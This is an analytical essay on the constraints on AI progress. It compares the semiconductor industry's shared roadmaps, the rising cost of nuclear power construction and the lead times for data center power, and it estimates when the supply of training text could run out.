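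Years of adapting and combining open models have not put them ahead of the best closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models are about 4.4 months behind, during which the length of task the best closed models can complete grows 1.74-fold. The gap is much wider on some work. In a test of scientific tasks reported by 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and most of the other open models scored below 10%. This evidence is limited because most people who adapt models want cheaper or more specialized ones and have little compute to compete at the frontier.

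Outside reuse can still speed up training research indirectly. Open weights let researchers experiment on large models they could never afford to train. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among the 2026 research papers that used a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one. Agents also help laboratories write code and run experiments, which affects the pace of algorithmic progress.

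How much those extra experiments help depends on the training recipe's design complexity, d\*. Suppose AI lets a laboratory try ten times as many ideas. In the McNerney model with γ = 1, the cost of a given result would fall by 90% if d\* were 1, 54% if it were 3, and 37% if it were 5. Nobody has measured d\* for a training recipe. The overlapping gains that Gundlach and colleagues found suggest that it is above 1, so a forecast should not assume that ten times as many experiments would bring ten times the improvement.

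Computing kept improving even though the steps of chipmaking were entangled. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and a small change in one can ruin the result of another. Intel therefore had new factories copy even minor details of a process that already worked, a policy it called Copy Exactly. The chip industry thus combined a tightly linked manufacturing process with modular products, much as AI combines a tightly linked training process with modular products today. But chipmakers could buy better lenses, light sources and chemicals from specialist suppliers who worked on them separately, while leading AI laboratories develop much of their training recipe in-house and keep it secret.

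## Shared roadmaps

Specialist suppliers sold chipmakers better lenses, light sources and chemicals, but a new generation of chips needed all of them at about the same time. For more than two decades the industry planned for this with a published timetable, which listed the technologies future chips would need and the years they would need them. AI companies share expectations, product schedules, tests and some standards, but they have no such timetable.

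### Why everything had to be ready together

To print a circuit, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer, a thin disk of silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. Other machines then etch the pattern and add new layers. Printing narrower lines may take light of a shorter wavelength, which requires a new resist. Inspection tools also have to detect smaller defects, and design software has to follow new rules. Different companies supply these products, and each may have to spend heavily for years before it has anything to sell.

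A supplier that finishes early has few customers until the others catch up, and one that finishes late delays everyone. If eight suppliers each have an independent 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all eight do is 17%.

Chipmakers were reluctant to help one another. Gargini (2023), in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, recalls Gordon Moore's advice at Intel: "Write it on Silicon not on paper". But by 1985 Japanese companies were making 92% of the memory chips sold in the United States. In 1987, 14 American chip companies and the US government formed SEMATECH, a research consortium with a budget of about $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. According to Gargini, SEMATECH stalled at first because no member wanted to give away secrets. It became useful after it turned to improving the equipment that all its members bought, which they could do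 together without revealing much about their own factories.

### How the roadmap worked

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, prepared its first roadmap in 1992 and a fuller national one in 1994. Kyu, in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, uses the published editions to explain the method. Each edition looked 15 years ahead, enough for five generations of chips at the three-year pace of the time. The 1994 edition included these targets for memory chips:

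| Year of first shipment | Smallest feature (micrometers) | Bits per chip | Cost per bit (thousandths of a cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.35 | 64 million | 0.017 |
| 1998 | 0.25 | 256 million | 0.007 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 1 billion | 0.003 |
| 2004 | 0.13 | 4 billion | 0.001 |
| 2007 | 0.10 | 16 billion | 0.0005 |
| 2010 | 0.07 | 64 billion | 0.0002 |

Eight working groups, covering areas such as lithography, wiring and packaging, then worked out what their technologies would have to achieve. In later editions, they colored each requirement white if manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow if they knew of a workable one, and red if nobody knew how to meet it. Engineers called the red boxes the "redbrick wall".

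The 2001 edition of the roadmap gave the area of a memory cell as 0.135 square micrometers that year and set a target of 0.0041 for 2013, a 33-fold reduction. The 2013 target was marked in red, meaning that no solution was known. By 2007 researchers had found one, which required a radically different transistor structure, and Kyu considers the obstacle overcome by 2013. Such problems typically took 12 to 15 years to solve and bring to mass production, so it helped to identify them early.

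The roadmap influenced what others funded, although it assigned no work and provided no money. Khan (2017) reports in *Scaling Moore's Wall* that the industry's body for funding university research reorganized its programs to match the chapters of the 1994 edition. Academics also cited problems listed in the roadmap when they applied for grants.

Kyu identifies two conditions that made such long-range planning possible. Dennard scaling let engineers calculate most of a future chip's properties from its feature size, and they understood the physics well enough to predict where existing solutions would fail. The forecasts became much worse once simple scaling broke down. According to Khan, the roadmap's 2003 edition projected that processor clock speeds would rise from about 3 gigahertz to 53 by 2018, but heat kept them close to their 2003 level. Memory also fell behind. Samsung did not announce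 a chip with half the capacity targeted for 2010 until 2023.

### The end of the international roadmap

In 1998 the American association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to take part, and the national roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). About a thousand experts contributed, many from competing companies.

The last edition came out in July 2016. The American association explained that industry leaders wanted "new ways to advance semiconductor research", according to HPCwire. According to Khan, the number of companies with their own factories at the leading edge had fallen from 29 in 2001 to 8 by 2015, and the survivors were large enough to deal with suppliers directly. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought stakes in ASML, the Dutch company developing the next generation of lithography machines. Chips were also becoming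 more specialized, which made it harder to agree on one set of targets.

The engineering society IEEE replaced the ITRS with the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which still covers the next 15 years but focuses more on complete systems and their uses. The 2017 edition placed the redbrick wall for memory cells four years away, compared with 12 years in the 2001 ITRS.

### How much the roadmap sped up progress

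The economist Kenneth Flamm has studied whether coordination made chips improve faster. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, explains that in 1992 SEMATECH set out to shorten the time between chip generations from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap still assumed three years, but the next generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition adopted the two-year pace. Prices, adjusted for quality, then began to fall much faster:

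| Product | Yearly price fall, 1991–1995 | Yearly price fall, 1995–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 40% | 62% |
| Main memory (DRAM) | 8% | 53% |
| Power transistors | 1% | 10% |

The shorter cycle explains only a small part of the fall in microprocessor prices in the late 1990s. If each generation halves the cost of a transistor, a three-year cycle lowers that cost by 21% a year and a two-year cycle lowers it by 29%. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the 29% decline comes from the shorter cycle. Flamm estimates between a sixth and a third. But new generations accounted for only about half of the fall in microprocessor prices, so the shorter cycle explains roughly 8–17% of the total fall. This estimate leaves out some benefits of smaller transistors, such as higher speed.

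The roadmap's contribution must be smaller still, because competition was also shortening the cycle. Gargini, a former Intel executive, says Intel chose a two-year cycle in 1989 to catch up with its Japanese rivals. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, calculates that Intel was three years behind the memory makers in 1991 and caught up in 1997. Intel's decision could not have directly advanced the leading edge before 1997, but it put pressure on the companies ahead. Khan likewise credits competition in microprocessors with pushing the industry ahead of its roadmap.

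Flamm concludes that explicit coordination "apparently succeeded" in raising the pace for more than a decade. The hedge is appropriate because there was no second chip industry, one without a roadmap, to compare with the first. Flamm helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies, so this is partly an insider's assessment.

Chips were improving quickly before any formal roadmap existed. From the mid-1970s, for example, the capacity of memory chips quadrupled about every three years. The roadmap may have sped up this progress and helped sustain it, but could not have started it.

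### Prophecy, coordination or management tool

Moore's law may have coordinated the industry before the roadmap did. Mollick (2006) describes its reputation as the leading example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which companies base production goals on the law and seem to confirm it by meeting them. Flamm explains why companies would keep to the schedule even when it did not maximize their profits. A company that slowed down alone could lose its market to faster rivals, and if its rivals slowed down too, it gained no advantage over them. Despite repeated calls in the 2000s to return to three-year cycles to improve profits, the two-year pace continued.

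Shared expectations were not always enough to bring about a planned change. The industry expected to move from wafers 300 millimeters across to 450-millimeter ones, which would have spread processing costs over more chips. It formed a consortium to develop the equipment, but Intel and Samsung pulled out, and chipmakers had still not introduced the larger wafers by 2020. Mollick also finds that the praise for Moore's law does not match its actual performance.

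Another view is that formal coordination deserves the main credit. This explanation fits the 1990s and 2000s best, when each generation of chips depended on more new materials and machines from more suppliers, but it cannot account for the first 25 years of improvement.

In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, the historian of technology Christophe Lécuyer (2020) argues that Moore designed his law as a management tool at Fairchild and then Intel, to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. In his account, Intel could keep up the pace only if other companies developed the right equipment and materials, so Moore and close associates promoted the law throughout the industry. They later established the national and international roadmaps to set the direction and speed of innovation. The record supports much of this. Moore was the first chair of the committee that oversaw the American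 roadmap, and Gargini led the American delegation to the ITRS. But Gargini says that Intel trailed in manufacturing technology throughout the 1990s, so it could influence the timetable without being ahead.

The explanations are compatible. A powerful company can promote an expectation that its rivals feel forced to meet, and a formal roadmap can help suppliers prepare for it. AI has a widely shared expectation and a dominant chip company, but no comparable roadmap.

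### What AI companies share

The shared expectation in AI is that models will keep improving with scale. *AI's Scale* (MacKenzie, 2026) quotes Sam Altman describing OpenAI's early belief in this as almost religious. OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law measurements then gave the belief empirical support. Albanie's *Reflections on 2025* suggests that many senior engineers elsewhere were persuaded only in 2025. The belief can partly fulfill itself, because laboratories that expect larger models to be better order more chips, which gives chipmakers the money and a reason to build hardware for still larger models. According to MacKenzie, companies also spend because they fear that whichever has the best model will take most of the market.

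Lens makers could use Moore's law to estimate roughly when chipmakers would want finer lines. Memory makers can't use a scaling law to predict when laboratories will want faster memory, because a scaling law contains no dates.

Chipmakers publish some dates in their product schedules. In March 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin for 2026, Rubin Ultra for 2027 and another generation, Feynman, for 2028. It also said that a rack of Rubin Ultra chips would draw about 600 kilowatts, which gave data center builders two years to plan for the power and cooling. If Lécuyer is right about Moore's law, Nvidia's schedule is its closest equivalent in AI, because a dominant company is telling the businesses it depends on what to prepare for. But Nvidia can change its plans without its rivals' agreement, as it did when it reportedly raised Rubin's power rating by more than 25%.

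Several AI standards help products work together, but they set no performance targets for later years. In April 2025 the standards body JEDEC published the standard for HBM4, a type of fast memory for AI chips. It doubled the number of data connections to each memory stack, and competing memory makers can design for the same interface. Seven companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel, agreed in 2023 on common formats for low-precision numbers. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred the Model Context Protocol, a standard for AI agents, to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

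Common benchmarks give laboratories targets, and well-known ones can attract a lot of research. But engineers cannot work backward from a score as they could from a feature size. A target for a smaller memory cell implied a certain line width and insulator thickness, which suppliers could start working on, whereas a target of 90% on a mathematics test does not imply any particular network design, training data or chip. An AI version of the ITRS would therefore be difficult to write even if every laboratory wanted to take part.

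### What is missing

Individual laboratories set dated goals. In October 2025 OpenAI said it was aiming for an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and as a full AI researcher by March 2028. It did not publish a list of what suppliers or other researchers would have to develop first.

The ITRS's red boxes have no real equivalent in AI. Researchers publish many open problems, but the leading laboratories have no regular forum where they agree on which problems are likely to stop progress, and when. They also have reasons not to disclose a serious obstacle, since doing so could help competitors or worry investors. METR's analysis of what might hold back research at Anthropic would have been useful in such a forum, but Anthropic redacted it.

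Frontier methods are often secret too. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Secrecy alone does not rule out a roadmap. Chipmakers also guarded their methods, but they could publish what they needed from suppliers without revealing how they would use it. AI laboratories could do the same for chips, memory and networks, but it would be harder for training methods, which they develop largely in-house.

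Antitrust law could be another obstacle. Flamm notes that governments might normally be suspicious of competitors that coordinate the introduction of new technology. A US law from the 1980s gave registered research consortia limited antitrust immunity, which protected SEMATECH and the roadmaps. AI laboratories that wanted to agree on a common pace for new models might need similar protection.

### Export controls and separate timetables

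The ITRS was an international effort to plan chipmaking. Mainland China's industry association did not sponsor it, but anyone could read the published roadmap and plan around it. Export controls now make common planning much harder. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment since 2022, and ASML has never been able to sell its most advanced lithography machines there.

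The rules have also changed too often for long-term planning. In April 2025 the US government required licenses to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. The government agreed to allow sales again that summer, and in December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200. In November 2026 a new rule extended the controls beyond exports to China by requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. China proposed its own controls in October 2026 on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters.

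Hardware makers are increasingly planning for separate markets. In September 2025 the Chinese company Huawei published a schedule for its own AI chips through 2028 and plans to use memory it had developed itself. Suppliers that can sell to only one market have fewer customers to pay for their research, and companies in each market repeat some of the other's work. American chipmakers formed a research cooperative in 1982 partly because, as Kyu notes, they could no longer afford such duplication.

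AI methods still cross borders more easily than chips do. Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish model weights and technical reports, and China's proposed controls exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases.

### Whether competition is enough

AI may not need a shared roadmap if competition and imitation can serve the same purpose. Chips improved quickly before 1992 without one, and AI chips have kept improving quickly since the ITRS ended. A few laboratories and chip companies can negotiate directly, as the largest chipmakers did with ASML. Successful methods also spread quickly despite secrecy. For example, DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI first showed o1.

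This is a good argument for the next few years, but competition has been less effective at funding research that takes longer to pay off. Khan reports that large chipmakers cut back basic research in the 1980s and 1990s, as the returns became harder to capture. In 2005 the industry and government started a program to find a successor to the conventional transistor. Its funding averaged about $20 million a year, a tenth of SEMATECH's original budget, and researchers had not found a successor by 2017.

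Conventional AI chips may have 10 to 22 years before they reach their estimated efficiency ceiling. If a replacement takes 12 to 15 years, like the hardest problems on the ITRS, serious work may have to begin long before the ceiling reduces any company's sales. A company that funds this work alone risks helping its competitors as much as itself, and AI has no shared roadmap that companies could use to persuade each other to contribute.

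## Electricity, construction and the comparison with nuclear power

An AI chip is useless until it has a data center and a power supply. Buyers now wait years for gas turbines, transformers and grid connections, and AI companies have no shared roadmap with the firms that provide them. Nuclear power is a worrying precedent for an industry that depends on large construction projects, because in many countries reactors became more expensive as builders gained experience.

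### Rising costs in France and the United States

France had about the best conditions for learning that any nuclear program has enjoyed. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, describes how the country built 58 reactors totaling 66 gigawatts (billion watts) of capacity, which came to supply close to 80% of its electricity. A single national utility ordered the reactors in batches of the same design, and safety rules stayed stable. Even so, the inflation-adjusted cost per kilowatt of capacity more than tripled between the first and last generations of reactors, and average construction time doubled.

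| Series | Size of each reactor (GW) | Number built | Average construction time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 0.9 | 6 | 63 |
| CP1 | 0.9 | 18 | 65 |
| CP2 | 0.9 | 10 | 67 |
| P4 | 1.3 | 8 | 78 |
| P'4 | 1.3 | 12 | 90 |
| N4 | 1.5 | 4 | 126 |

Construction time hardly changed over the first 34 reactors, all based on one American design. The delays grew when France moved to larger reactors and then to a new French design, the N4. Planners had expected larger reactors to cost less per kilowatt, but more complex building sites and longer construction canceled the savings.

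American costs rose much faster. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. Construction costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt to nearly $11,000.

### The dispute over other countries

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) argued that researchers had drawn general conclusions from two unrepresentative countries. They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. The Breakthrough Institute's summary of the study describes the United States as an outlier. Costs rose much less in many other countries and fell continuously in South Korea, which began by importing large foreign reactors and left design, construction and operation to one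 utility. Lovering and colleagues concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear power.

*A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objected that the study used overnight costs, which leave out interest during construction. Suppose a builder spends $5 billion on a plant in equal yearly amounts and pays 8% interest until it opens. The total comes to $6.1 billion if construction takes five years and $7.5 billion if it takes ten, but the overnight cost is $5 billion in both cases. Koomey and colleagues also pointed out that South Korea was the only country whose costs seemed to fall in the modern era, and that its figures came from its own utility and were not independently audited. They objected too that nobody else could see the data, but the Breakthrough Institute now offers it for download.

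The criticism weakens the Korean exception more than it weakens the finding that American costs rose unusually steeply. Both sides agree that a country's institutions strongly affect its nuclear costs, so there is no single nuclear learning rate to apply to AI. It is more useful to find out what drove nuclear costs up and check whether data centers have the same problem.

### Where the extra money went

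*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity. Mixing different designs did not explain the increase. Costs rose within each of the four most-used standard designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

One study divided the cost of a standard reactor into 61 accounts and calculated each account's share of the total increase between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase, although the reactor model had not changed. New safety rules led designers to revise plants already under construction, so crews had to redo finished work.

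Workers also got less done. In a survey from the period, they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, overcrowded work areas and clashes between crews. Their rate of installing steel and concrete fell five to six times as fast as in construction generally. At two recent American projects, crews placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the rates assumed in industry guidelines.

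Safety rules were only part of the reason nuclear construction costs rose. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete structure around the reactor. They attribute about 30% of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 directly to safety-related interference with work on site. Another 30% came from design changes, some of them also for safety, and most of the rest came from deteriorating work on site. These shares are rough, and the building accounts for only a few percent of a plant's cost.

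Reactor builders also had few chances to learn. One industry guideline assumes that costs fall 6% with each doubling of capacity. Going from 2 reactors to 64 takes five doublings, which would cut costs by only 27% in total. A single redesign or long delay could easily cancel that saving. Solar panel capacity, by contrast, doubled about 21 times.

### Buildings full of factory-made parts

A large AI data center costs more per gigawatt than a nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else, including buildings, electrical equipment and land. The cost is about $30 billion per gigawatt of power for the whole site, which includes cooling and other overheads. The Vogtle expansion in Georgia, a notoriously expensive nuclear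 project, had an estimated cost of about $11 billion per gigawatt in 2020.

About two thirds of a data center's cost is mass-produced hardware. Koomey and colleagues found that making many more units, as solar panel factories do, lowers costs far more effectively than making each unit larger, as the nuclear industry did. AI companies do both, putting mass-produced chips into ever larger buildings.

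Data center owners also replace those chips every few years, whereas a reactor's basic design stays fixed for decades. Suppose the hardware and construction for a certain amount of compute cost $44 billion today. If chips' performance per dollar rises 49% a year and their energy efficiency rises 40% a year, then in three years the same compute will need about $9 billion of hardware and a site 2.7 times smaller. Even if construction costs per gigawatt double, the total will be about $19 billion, a fall of 56%. Construction problems like those of nuclear power would therefore slow the fall in compute costs but not reverse it unless chips also stopped improving.

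Replacing chips can also raise a site's output without a larger power connection. At the same rate of improvement, new chips would give a 1 GW site 2.7 times its original compute after three years. But owners may have to rebuild the cooling and wiring. One advanced server rack could have the same peak demand as 65 households by 2027, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

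### How quickly companies can build

Companies build data centers far faster than reactors. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. xAI completed its first Colossus data center in 122 days, but it started with an existing factory building. Epoch AI counts a site as operational when its first electrical load appears, so the two-year figure doesn't mean that companies can finish a multi-gigawatt campus in that time.

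The largest sites now need about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces, or more. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data center in 2017 and was due to grow from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026. Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, has a planned capacity of 5,000 megawatts, according to Quartz (2026). Epoch AI expected Hyperion's first phase to start operating in January 2028 but could give no clear completion date for the whole site.

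Builders get many more chances to learn from data centers than from reactors. *AI data center build advances at full speed* (Arnold, 2026) counts 831 sites under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, with more than 23 GW of combined capacity. But builders still do much of the work by hand. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Patel and Dean, 2025) compares it to building a car in a driveway from parts shipped from several countries, and suggests making complete computing halls in factories. Recent American reactors used factory-made modules, but the modules still needed welding, piping and inspection on site, and overall productivity did not improve. Data centers have a better chance of benefiting from factory production because they don't need nuclear-grade inspection.

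If data center construction repeats nuclear power's fall in productivity, the most likely cause is a labor shortage. The 1.2 GW site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, has more than 5,000 workers. Using a simple extrapolation, Patel and Dean estimate that 100 GW would take 417,000 people, while the United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. They assume that companies build all 100 GW at once, and higher pay can attract workers from other projects. Even so, companies that hire this many people quickly may have the same inexperienced crews and crowded sites that slowed reactor construction.

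### The wait for power

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected about 1,000 TWh for 2030 in its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. That is growth of about 16% a year. The IEA's April projection was 950 TWh, or about 3% of world demand, according to Enlit. AI-focused data centers would account for 465 TWh of that, three times as much as in 2025.

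Those figures imply that growth in compute will slow sharply. If AI data centers triple their electricity use by 2030 and chips do 40% more work per unit of energy each year, the world's AI compute will grow about 16-fold in five years, compared with about 119-fold at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year. The IEA's projection partly reflects what suppliers can deliver. AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Yet the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps its outlook for 2030 close to that of a year earlier because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains.

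*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's account of the agency's research, gives lead times of about five years for gas turbines, two to three for transformers and one to two for high-end memory. Connecting a large new power source to the American grid takes more than five years, according to Patel and Dean. The demand is also highly concentrated. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counted 93 large AI projects with a planned capacity of about 50 GW, roughly equal to Britain's peak demand. In some major markets, planned data centers would need more power than the whole market's current peak demand, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026).

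Many of these projects will never open. GlobeSt describes "phantom data centers", whose developers ask for power without firm plans to build. By February 2025, the Texas grid operator, whose record peak demand was 85.5 GW, had received requests for 99 GW of new connections, including 41 GW for data centers. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, warns that utilities could waste hundreds of billions of dollars if they build for demand that never arrives. France made that mistake with reactors. In 1973, its planners expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430.

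Developers are looking for alternatives to grid power. They have proposed 70 GW of power plants at data centers, but only 5.6 GW is under construction. They have also contracted for 45 GW of small modular reactors, which would expose them directly to nuclear construction costs. A cheaper option is to use less power when demand on the grid is highest. Patel and Dean cite a Duke University study which found that the American grid could accommodate 76 GW of additional data centers if they used less power during about 22 hours a year.

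Local opposition could make the wait longer. Phillips reports that resistance to AI construction was a prominent issue in the November 2026 elections and expects it to raise costs. Residents object to noise, water use and emissions, and worry about their electricity bills. Lovins cites a Virginia study that found AI could add $14 to $37 a month to household bills by 2040. Developers can move some projects elsewhere, but places with spare power are already scarce.

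### Why speed matters more than price

Electricity is only a small part of the cost of running an AI chip. The example below uses Epoch AI's construction costs for one kilowatt of server power. It assumes that the hardware lasts three years and the rest of the site 15, that the servers and their cooling draw 1.2 kilowatts on average, and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. It leaves out interest, staff and repairs.

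| Item | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | $10,000 | 85% |
| Buildings, cooling and other site costs | $930 | 8% |
| Electricity | $840 | 7% |

At these rates, a Rubin GPU running at its full 2.3 kilowatts would cost about $27,000 a year, including about $1,900 for electricity. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by only 7%. Even if the chips lasted five years, electricity would make up only 11% of the total.

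Delays cost much more. If hardware sits idle for six months while its owner waits for a connection, the owner loses $5,000 per kilowatt, or $5 billion for a site with 1 GW of servers. Tripling the price of electricity would add about the same amount over three years, so a company that already has its chips should be willing to pay up to three times the normal price for power to avoid the wait.

Patel and Dean argue that this willingness to pay will increase supply. The largest turbine makers expect to sell about 100 GW of gas turbines for $100 billion over five years, and they invest about $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If AI companies paid double, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. Power generation accounts for only about 7% of a data center's cost, so buyers could afford the higher price.

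A buyer who pays a high price can move to the front of the queue immediately, but the queue does not get shorter until manufacturers build more factories. Those factories take decades to pay for themselves. Turbine makers expanded in the early 2000s for a boom in electricity demand that never came, and some of them nearly went bankrupt, so they have good reason to ask for large deposits or long contracts before expanding again. The reply is therefore more convincing for the 2030s than for the next two or three years.

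### Lead times and the growth of compute

Epoch AI argues that the growth of compute will slow because larger investments take longer to complete, even if no single shortage stops that growth. A laboratory can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately and buy up to $1 billion worth in about six months. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years, and a very large site with its own power plant takes two to three. An investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years.

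On this estimate, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors are unlikely to risk a thousandfold increase all at once, so they expand in steps and wait to see the returns on each one. As each step takes longer, the delays accumulate. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment moved that date to about 2035. Training runs could keep growing at the old pace for another year or two if laboratories gave them a larger share of total compute.

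The argument depends on investors waiting for results before they commit more money. Epoch AI acknowledges that investors could instead judge progress from better tests, that developers can seek permits before they have funding, and that the effect could be half as large as estimated. Companies have started new sites before the previous ones had time to pay off.

Total AI computing capacity is still growing quickly, but growth in the largest sites seems to have paused. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecasts that no data center will have meaningfully more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It forecasts that Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will then return growth to its earlier trend of doubling every seven months. If those sites open on time, the pause will look like an ordinary gap between large projects. If they are a year or more late, Epoch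 AI's argument will be much stronger.

### Safety rules after an accident

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Regulators then required much more documentation of construction work, and the rate at which crews installed steel and concrete dropped sharply within a year. But the industry was already in trouble. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of American nuclear cancellations came before the accident.

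AI companies in the United States face a looser and less predictable system. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded that this amounts to licensing in practice.

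In September the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Rules like these would affect AI differently from nuclear power. Inspectors have to check every reactor, while a laboratory can test a model once and then run millions of copies. A review before release also delays each model without necessarily slowing the next one. If the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the longest tasks public models can complete would be about 17% shorter than those the newest models can complete under a 30-day review, and about 68% shorter under a six-month review. In both cases the public models would keep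 improving at the same rate if laboratories could keep training and using new models internally.

A serious incident, such as a major cyberattack carried out with a leading model, could remove that condition. The government might turn voluntary access into a formal license, restrict models already in use, or stop some training and internal use while it investigated. The June withdrawal showed that the government can act against a released model without a new law. Data centers could still run older models, and users could keep open-weight models they had downloaded, so the incident would affect the price of existing abilities less than it would affect progress at the frontier.

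The history of nuclear power suggests that companies should worry about changing rules as well as strict ones. American builders had to redo finished work when requirements changed, and a laboratory could face a similar expense if a new standard forced it to retrain a finished model. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework. Until it does, laboratories will have to guess which tests their next models must pass.

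## The supply of training data

A laboratory with enough chips and electricity still needs data to train its models. Chipmaking had no close parallel to this limit. Silicon is the second most common element in the Earth's crust, and although it is difficult to purify, chipmakers never came close to running out. Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote for other reasons, and paying people to write more is hardly practical. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues calculate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

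If a laboratory increases parameters and training tokens at the same rate, as DeepMind's scaling law roughly recommends, 100 times the compute calls for a model 10 times as large and 10 times as many tokens:

D ∝ √C

Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, which by this rule requires the number of training tokens to grow about 2.2-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues found that datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year. They estimated that text on the web grows 0–10% a year.

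### How much text there is

To estimate the stock of training data, Villalobos and colleagues started with the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. They estimated the stock of images and video in equivalent text tokens.

| Source | Trillions of tokens | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
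| All indexed web pages | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images | 300 | – |
| Video | 1,350 | – |

Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10–40% of web text is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed, and that training on it repeatedly can increase its effective size up to fivefold. These adjustments leave the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. They project that a single training run will use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, and will take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The date moves a year earlier if laboratories train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run.

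This forecast comes from the 2024 revision of the paper, which first appeared in 2022. Published datasets have since grown more slowly than projected. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would give 58 trillion in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens, about 8% of the estimated stock, for the larger of its two models. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had already used 40 trillion in 2025.

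The leading closed laboratories do not publish their figures, and their training runs are much larger. Grok 4 used about a hundredth of the compute at which text is forecast to run out. If compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would reach that level in mid-2028, so the forecast's original date is still plausible. Text would run out later if more of the compute went to reinforcement learning.

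Mixture-of-experts models could exhaust the supply of training data sooner. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay, cites measurements showing that a model using one thirty-second of its parameters at a time needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a standard model. By the essay's calculation, a 2026 training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP could therefore use 400 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's larger model trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

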